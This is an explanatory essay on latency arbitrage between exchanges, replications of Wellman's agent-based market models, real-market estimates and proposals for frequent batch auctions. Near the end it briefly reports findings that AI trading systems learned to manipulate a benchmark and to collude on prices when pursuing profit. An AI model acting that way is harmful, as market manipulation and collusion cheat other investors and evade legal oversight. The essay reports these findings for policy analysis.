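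Duffin and Cartlidge attribute the call market's loss to secrecy, since ZIP traders learn from other traders' orders and a call market hides those orders until it clears. But some of the loss comes from the steep discount for waiting, which they kept from the 2013 model when calculating surplus. With a clearing interval of one second, an order waits about half a second on average, and the discount removes 26% of its gain.

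### Does the criticism reach the 2016 model?

In the 2016 model, investors choose their own shading, so the results don't depend on a single arbitrary value of R. The widest range they can choose, 0 to 2,500, is far below the 12,000 at which Duffin and Cartlidge's results reversed. But the offsets should be judged relative to the spread of personal valuations, which is much smaller in the 2016 model. Duffin and Cartlidge's valuations run from 63,000 to 137,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 21,600 if they are evenly spread, compared with about 2,200 in the 2016 model.

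| Setting | Largest offset | Offset divided by spread of valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Duffin and Cartlidge, original R | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Duffin and Cartlidge, where splitting starts to hurt | 12,000 | 0.6 |
| Duffin and Cartlidge, highest surplus | just under 30,000 | 1.4 |
| 2016 model, widest strategy | 2,500 | 1.1 |

By this rough measure, the 2016 investors can shade enough to avoid most bad trades, and in equilibrium many of them use the widest range on the list. The objection to R is therefore much weaker for the 2016 results. The list may still be too short, because traders who use its widest range might have chosen a wider one if it had been available.

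The ZIP results are a more serious challenge. ZIP traders learn from prices during a run, whereas traders in the 2016 model choose a strategy beforehand and can't learn from prices. But Duffin and Cartlidge did not check whether a ZIP trader could earn more by following some other rule. A better test would add ZIP to the list of strategies and search for equilibria again, with and without the arbitrageur and the call market.

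### Two sentences that changed the result

*Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in the 2016 model. The researchers rebuilt the model and ran it with Wah and Wellman's published equilibrium strategies. Their results depended on the rule for accepting a price already on offer, which the 2016 paper describes in two sentences.

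In their first version, a trader looks at both its home exchange and the public quote, and bids exactly the price it wants to accept. They then examined code that Wellman's group had released for a later study. In that code, the trader looks only at its home exchange and bids its full valuation if the price there is good enough.

Suppose a buyer values a share at 100,000 and sees a seller at 99,500 on its home exchange. Under the rule in the code, the buyer bids 100,000. An outdated public quote shows a seller at 99,400 on the other exchange, so the order goes there, but that seller has gone. The order waits there at 100,000, visible to other traders. The arbitrageur buys at 99,500 on the home exchange, sells to the buyer at 100,000, and keeps the 500 that the buyer should have gained.

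The table shows what each rule does in environment 1 at a delay of 100.

| Surplus | 2016 paper | First version | Rule from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single continuous exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no arbitrageur | 10,373 | 12,353 | 10,165 |
| Two exchanges with arbitrageur: investors | 5,919 | 11,087 | 4,886 |
| Two exchanges with arbitrageur: arbitrageur | 3,487 | 477 | 4,279 |

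The rule from the code comes much closer to the 2016 figures but does not match them exactly, and the released code as a whole does not reproduce them either. If the 2016 traders followed this rule, most of the arbitrageur's profit came from investors bidding carelessly. With the more careful rule, arbitrage still lowers total surplus in 11 of the 13 cases, but two exchanges with an arbitrageur now do better than a single exchange in 12 of them.

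Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did not simulate call markets, so the main case for Wellman's proposal remains untested under the careful rule. Their figures give some reason to doubt it. In environment 2 at a delay of 50, two exchanges with an arbitrageur yield about 152,200, well above the 141,816 that Wah and Wellman reported for the call market. The two exchanges yield more than the call market in eight of the 13 cases, sometimes narrowly. The comparison is not yet fair, because the careful rule might also improve the call market, and traders who followed it might settle on different strategies.

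The first version also shows how much the choice of equilibrium matters. With no delay, its traders see the same prices whether there is one exchange or two, so the two markets are effectively identical. Yet surplus in environment 1 is 12% higher with two exchanges, because Ratliff-Crain and colleagues ran each market with its own published mix of strategies. That gap is larger than the 9% loss from arbitrage reported in the 2016 tables at a delay of 100.

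Ratliff-Crain and colleagues thank Wellman for helpful discussions, but he appears not to have published a reply to either replication. In 2024 he, Chris Mascioli and other colleagues published a market simulator for traders that learn by deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. The simulator can represent several exchanges at once, though according to Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, researchers have generally not used such simulators to study markets split across exchanges.

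## Evidence from real exchanges and the governance of fast automated traders, up to 2026

Simulations can show how latency arbitrage might reduce surplus, but not how much latency arbitrage occurs. Estimates from real markets range from millions of dollars a year to billions, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### How large is the problem?

Wah searched 2014 US trading records for moments when a trader could buy a share on one exchange and sell it for more on another. A Reuters story, *Potential profit from U.S. 'latency arbitrage' trading may be $3 billion*, reported that she counted about 69 such opportunities per stock per day across 495 S&P 500 stocks. Someone who took them all would have made just over $3 billion in the year, or about $350 per opportunity.

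This figure is potential profit, and it is probably too high. Wah's study put the median duration of an opportunity at 0.87 seconds and described that as most likely an overestimate. If a gap worth hundreds of dollars stayed open that long, traders who react in microseconds would have taken it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, treat her profit figure as an upper bound, because she could not observe which gaps anyone could exploit. They say the same of the estimate by Dewhurst, Van Oort and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling of inefficiencies in the U.S. equity markets*, that traders lost over $2 billion to such price differences in 2016. For comparison, Duffin and Cartlidge cite an estimate of $1.25 billion for the profits of all high-frequency trading in US shares in 2013.

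In *How rigged are stock markets?*, Bartlett and McCrary (2023) asked the narrower question of how much a fast trader could earn from the delay in the public quote. For each trade in the 30 Dow Jones stocks between August 2015 and June 2016, they compared the publicly displayed NBBO with what it would have been without the delay. The delay averaged 1.1 milliseconds, and the two quotes agreed for 97% of the trades at the public price. A trader who picked off every outdated quote would have earned $14.4 million before costs, on $3.7 trillion of trades. Their upper estimates for the whole US market add up to roughly $230–300 million a year.

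They also argue that fast traders have better ways to make money than arbitrage. They compare the $14.4 million arbitrage profit with the $37 billion that traders could supposedly earn from a spread of about a penny a share on the same trades. The $37 billion figure is right only if a share costs $1. At $50 to $100 a share, which is more typical of Dow companies, the spread would earn $370–740 million. This is 25 to 50 times the arbitrage profit, not the 2,500 times they state, though their conclusion still holds.

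The arbitrage in Wellman's model falls outside this measurement. In the example from the first section, the arbitrageur buys at 105 and sells at 109 while the public quote shows 104 and 110. Bartlett and McCrary count only trades at the public BID or ASK, so they would miss both trades. They warn that their results do not rule out other kinds of latency arbitrage. But the 97% figure still fits poorly with the model, where investors lose out because late quotes send their orders to the wrong exchange. In Duffin and Cartlidge's version, up to a fifth of orders were misrouted. Misrouting is probably much rarer for shares in very large companies.

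Aquilina and colleagues measured the races directly. This is difficult with ordinary data, because an order book records the trader who got the share but not those who arrived too late. The team obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including the replies sent to traders whose attempts had failed. They counted a race whenever several firms tried to take or cancel the same outdated order at almost the same moment and some failed.

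The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner's trade showed a loss one second later in about a fifth of races.

Race profits came to 0.42 hundredths of a percent of trading volume, or $42 for every million dollars traded. Aquilina and colleagues applied this rate to share trading worldwide and estimated a total of about $5 billion a year, a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data on one exchange. If the London rate held for the $40 trillion of US trades that Bartlett and McCrary count each year, the US total would be about $1.7 billion. It makes sense that this is higher than Bartlett and McCrary's own estimate, because firms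 also race to react to price changes in other assets, such as futures.

None of these studies measures a loss of welfare. A race profit may be a pure transfer, like the arbitrageur's 4 in the example. To measure that loss, researchers would need to know what each investor thought the share was worth, and exchanges don't record that. There are therefore no figures from real exchanges to compare with the 7% and 9% losses in Wellman's simulations.

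### A separate argument for the same remedy

Economists arrived at Wellman's remedy, the frequent call market, through a different line of research. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. The two prices move together over minutes but not over milliseconds. One afternoon the futures price jumped about 2.5 points before the fund's price reacted, so the fastest trader could buy the fund and sell the futures. Aquilina and colleagues cite the three economists' estimate that arbitrage between the two was worth about $75 million a year.

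In their model, a dealer posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and public news reaches every firm at the same instant. The dealer tries to cancel its old price while the other firms try to trade against it. The exchange handles one message at a time, so with N equally fast firms, including the dealer, the dealer loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, or nine times in ten when there are ten firms.

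Dealers recover this cost from investors through the spread, s. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, gives the condition for equilibrium:

λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

The left side is what investors pay. They arrive at rate λ_invest, and each pays half the spread. The right side is what the winners of races earn. News arrives at rate λ_jump and moves the share's value by J, and a race is worth winning only if J is more than half the spread. If ten investors arrive each minute and news moves the value by 11 cents once a minute, the equilibrium spread is 2 cents. Each minute, the ten investors then pay 1 cent each, or 10 cents in total, and the winner of the race earns 11 − 1 = 10 cents.

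Firms keep entering the race until what they spend on speed equals what they can win. The 10 cents a minute they can win therefore all goes on faster equipment, and investors pay for it. Spread Networks' cable, for example, cost $300 million and cut the round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13.

In the London data, investors paid an effective spread of just over 0.03% of a trade's value. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce this cost by 17%. The figure assumes that batch auctions would end the races completely and that dealers would pass on the whole saving. They did not observe the reduction in a market that had switched to batch auctions.

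Wellman argues that a call market is more efficient because it matches buyers with better sellers, even without fast traders. Budish, Cramton and Shim's argument doesn't depend on that claim, on how far investors shade their bids, or on how orders reach an exchange, so the two replications that weakened Wellman's results don't affect it. It does assume a simplified market in which public news reveals exactly what a share is worth and traders can always sell at that value. They chose these conditions so that dealers would have no reason to charge a spread except for the races among fast traders.

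The two arguments leave open how often the market should clear. Du and Zhu model a trade-off in *Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions*. When auctions are less frequent, each attracts more trading interest, so a large order moves the price less, but shares take longer to reach the people who value them most after news arrives. If news is scheduled, the best auction frequency under natural conditions is the frequency of the news, but if news arrives at random, the best frequency can be far higher. Wellman's point that call markets bring trading closer to the pace of economic information is therefore a good guide to auction frequency for scheduled announcements, but not for unexpected news.

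### What exchanges and regulators have done

Giberson had argued that exchanges would fix the arms race themselves if it wasted their members' money. Budish, Lee and Shim later modelled this, and Budish summarises the results in his 2023 slides. In the model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would win customers and make a profit. But rivals would copy it, competition would push trading fees to zero, and all the exchanges would lose their income from selling speed. Budish puts that income at over $1 billion a year for US stock exchanges. The exchanges can therefore settle into an equilibrium where none of them adopts batch auctions. Wah had pointed to the same obstacle in 2013, with an estimate of $1.8 billion a year from practices such as renting out space beside exchange computers. Budish thinks a regulator might not need to mandate batch auctions, because persuading one exchange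 to start could be enough.

In Europe, Cboe introduced frequent auctions in 2015 and the London Stock Exchange followed in 2017, according to slides by Skouras from the Financial Markets Group (2023). By 2023 these auctions had a few percent of European share trading. They run alongside continuous trading, which Skouras, who had proposed a form of batch auction in 2012, called "defeating the purpose". They provide some evidence on whether traders would choose a call market, and so far most haven't. That fits the equilibria in Wellman's market-choice game where everyone stays on the continuous exchange. It fits less well with Budish's prediction that a lone adopter would succeed, though his model follows US rules. Because continuous trading never stopped, the European auctions can't show how closing it would affect surplus or spending on speed.

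Taiwan's stock exchange moved in the opposite direction in March 2020, when it replaced call auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Comparing trading before and after the change would mix the effects of the new rules with those of the pandemic, and five seconds is much longer than the intervals Wellman has suggested. The Tel Aviv exchange had earlier added continuous trading to a single daily auction. A study cited in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets* linked that change to better liquidity, but a comparison with a daily auction is weak evidence about auctions held every second.

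Other venues have tried deliberate delays, known as speed bumps. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, according to the consultancy Greenwich. Bartlett and McCrary give an example of the problem such delays address. An investor's buy order automatically follows the midpoint of the public quote. The quote is $161.11 to $161.15, so the order stands at $161.13. The best sell price then drops to $161.12. Before the venue updates the midpoint, a fast trader sells to the investor at $161.13 and buys at $161.12, making one cent a share. A 350-microsecond delay on incoming orders gives the venue time to update the midpoint before the fast trader's order reaches it.

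A delay of this kind protects orders that the exchange reprices itself. Traders still race for other orders, because an equal delay for everyone doesn't change who arrives first. Aquilina and colleagues list further proposals from exchanges in Chicago, London and elsewhere between 2016 and 2019. These could show whether slowing some orders helps, but not whether matching orders in batches does.

US regulators have been concentrating on a different rule. On 11 June 2026, the SEC announced a proposal to rescind Rules 611 and 610(e) of Regulation NMS (Newsfile, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)*). Rule 611 is the trade-through rule described in the first section. Rule 610(e) is meant to stop exchanges from displaying a buy price that equals or exceeds another exchange's sell price. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, voted against the trade-through rule when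 he was a commissioner (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*).

Repealing Rule 611 could help or hinder call markets, though it would not introduce them. At present, a call market that cleared at 104 while another exchange displayed a sell price of 103 would risk breaking the rule. Without the rule, it could clear at whatever price balanced its own orders. But Budish's model assumes that traders look for the best price on every exchange, and he argues that this search would bring a new call market its first customers. If repeal makes brokers less willing to search, a new call market will be harder to start.

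### Wellman's later public statements

*Is the regime of algorithmic traders making the financial world more dangerous?* (Center on Finance, Law and Policy, 2016) summarises an essay Wellman wrote for The Conversation in August 2016. He asked whether policymakers should change when markets match orders, now that trading programs respond to information faster than any human can. Kumar's profile *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016) quotes his hope that "we can redesign markets to make them safer for the AIs". He also hoped that experience with trading agents would teach regulators lessons for more advanced AI. With Rajan, he argued that trading agents will take more initiative as they become more capable, and that the legal and ethical limits on them need to be clearer.

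In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) again recommended batch auctions, this time held at intervals "such as every half-second" instead of every second, and said they would improve both fairness and efficiency. He did not mention Duffin and Cartlidge's contrary result on efficiency, which had already been published. He also described latency arbitrage as extracting profit "from trades that would have happened anyway". This explains why it might be unfair, but not why it would be inefficient. In his own simulations, surplus falls because the arbitrageur causes trades that would not otherwise have happened, like the one between the buyer at 9 and the seller at 8.

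### Limiting the agents or changing the venue

Forcing trading programs to slow down, for example by making each one wait a millisecond before it responds, would not change the order in which they respond, so the fastest would still win. The regulator would also have to check the inner workings of programs that firms keep secret, and Wellman told Kumar that government agencies are "really outgunned" on technology. A call market lets firms be as fast as they like but gives almost no advantage to a small lead, and the exchange can run one without knowing anything about the programs that trade on it.

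A frequent call market works only if the traders share a venue. If the same share also trades continuously elsewhere, fast firms can keep racing there. The delay must also be tolerable. Half a second hardly matters to someone saving for retirement, but it could matter to a dealer who sells futures and wants to buy the matching shares at once. The exchange must also keep the orders secret, as the 2013 letter stressed.

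Frequent call markets do less to reduce the value of longer leads. By the same reasoning as in the 2013 letter, if the market clears every half-second, a one-millisecond lead matters for 0.2% of news, but a 400-millisecond lead matters for 80%. In his testimony, Wellman said he expected large language models to let firms trade on far more written material. If one firm's model processes a company announcement two seconds before its rivals' models do, that firm can trade on it in four clearings before they catch up.

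Batching gives only partial protection against manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Wellman's 2016 slides reproduce an example from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. A futures trader wanted to buy 17 contracts at 115.86, so he placed sell orders for 261 contracts at higher prices to make the market look weak. After other traders had sold him the 17, he cancelled the sell orders. He then did the reverse to sell his 17 at 115.88. The whole sequence took about 0.6 seconds. In a call market with hidden orders, other traders would have seen the false orders only if he had left them in place until a clearing, when they might have traded. Batching would therefore make this kind of spoofing slower and riskier.

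Other kinds of manipulation don't depend on speed. Wellman told the senators his group had shown that an AI system could learn to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only objective was profit. Under US law, whether trading counts as manipulation often depends on intent, and he said it was unclear how that would apply to such a system. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports simulations in which trading algorithms learned to collude and manipulate prices. Programs that trade against each other in every auction of a call market could presumably learn to do the same.

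Faulty programs would also remain dangerous in a frequent call market. In August 2012, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of bad orders and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. A market that cleared every half-second would have cleared 5,400 times before the firm stopped the software. Batching might still make such errors less likely, because continuous trading gives firms a reason to skip safety checks that take time, as Budish notes.

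A frequent call market might also help when programs that work properly react badly to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, gives as an example of destabilising dynamics the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points. Wellman's slides list stability as a potential advantage of call markets, but his studies of latency arbitrage measured surplus and did not simulate a crash.

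Skouras expects speed to become more valuable outside finance too, as more goods are sold electronically. Batching could presumably work there as well, if the goods pass through a venue that can collect requests for a short time before allocating them. It could not restrain fast agents that don't need a common venue.
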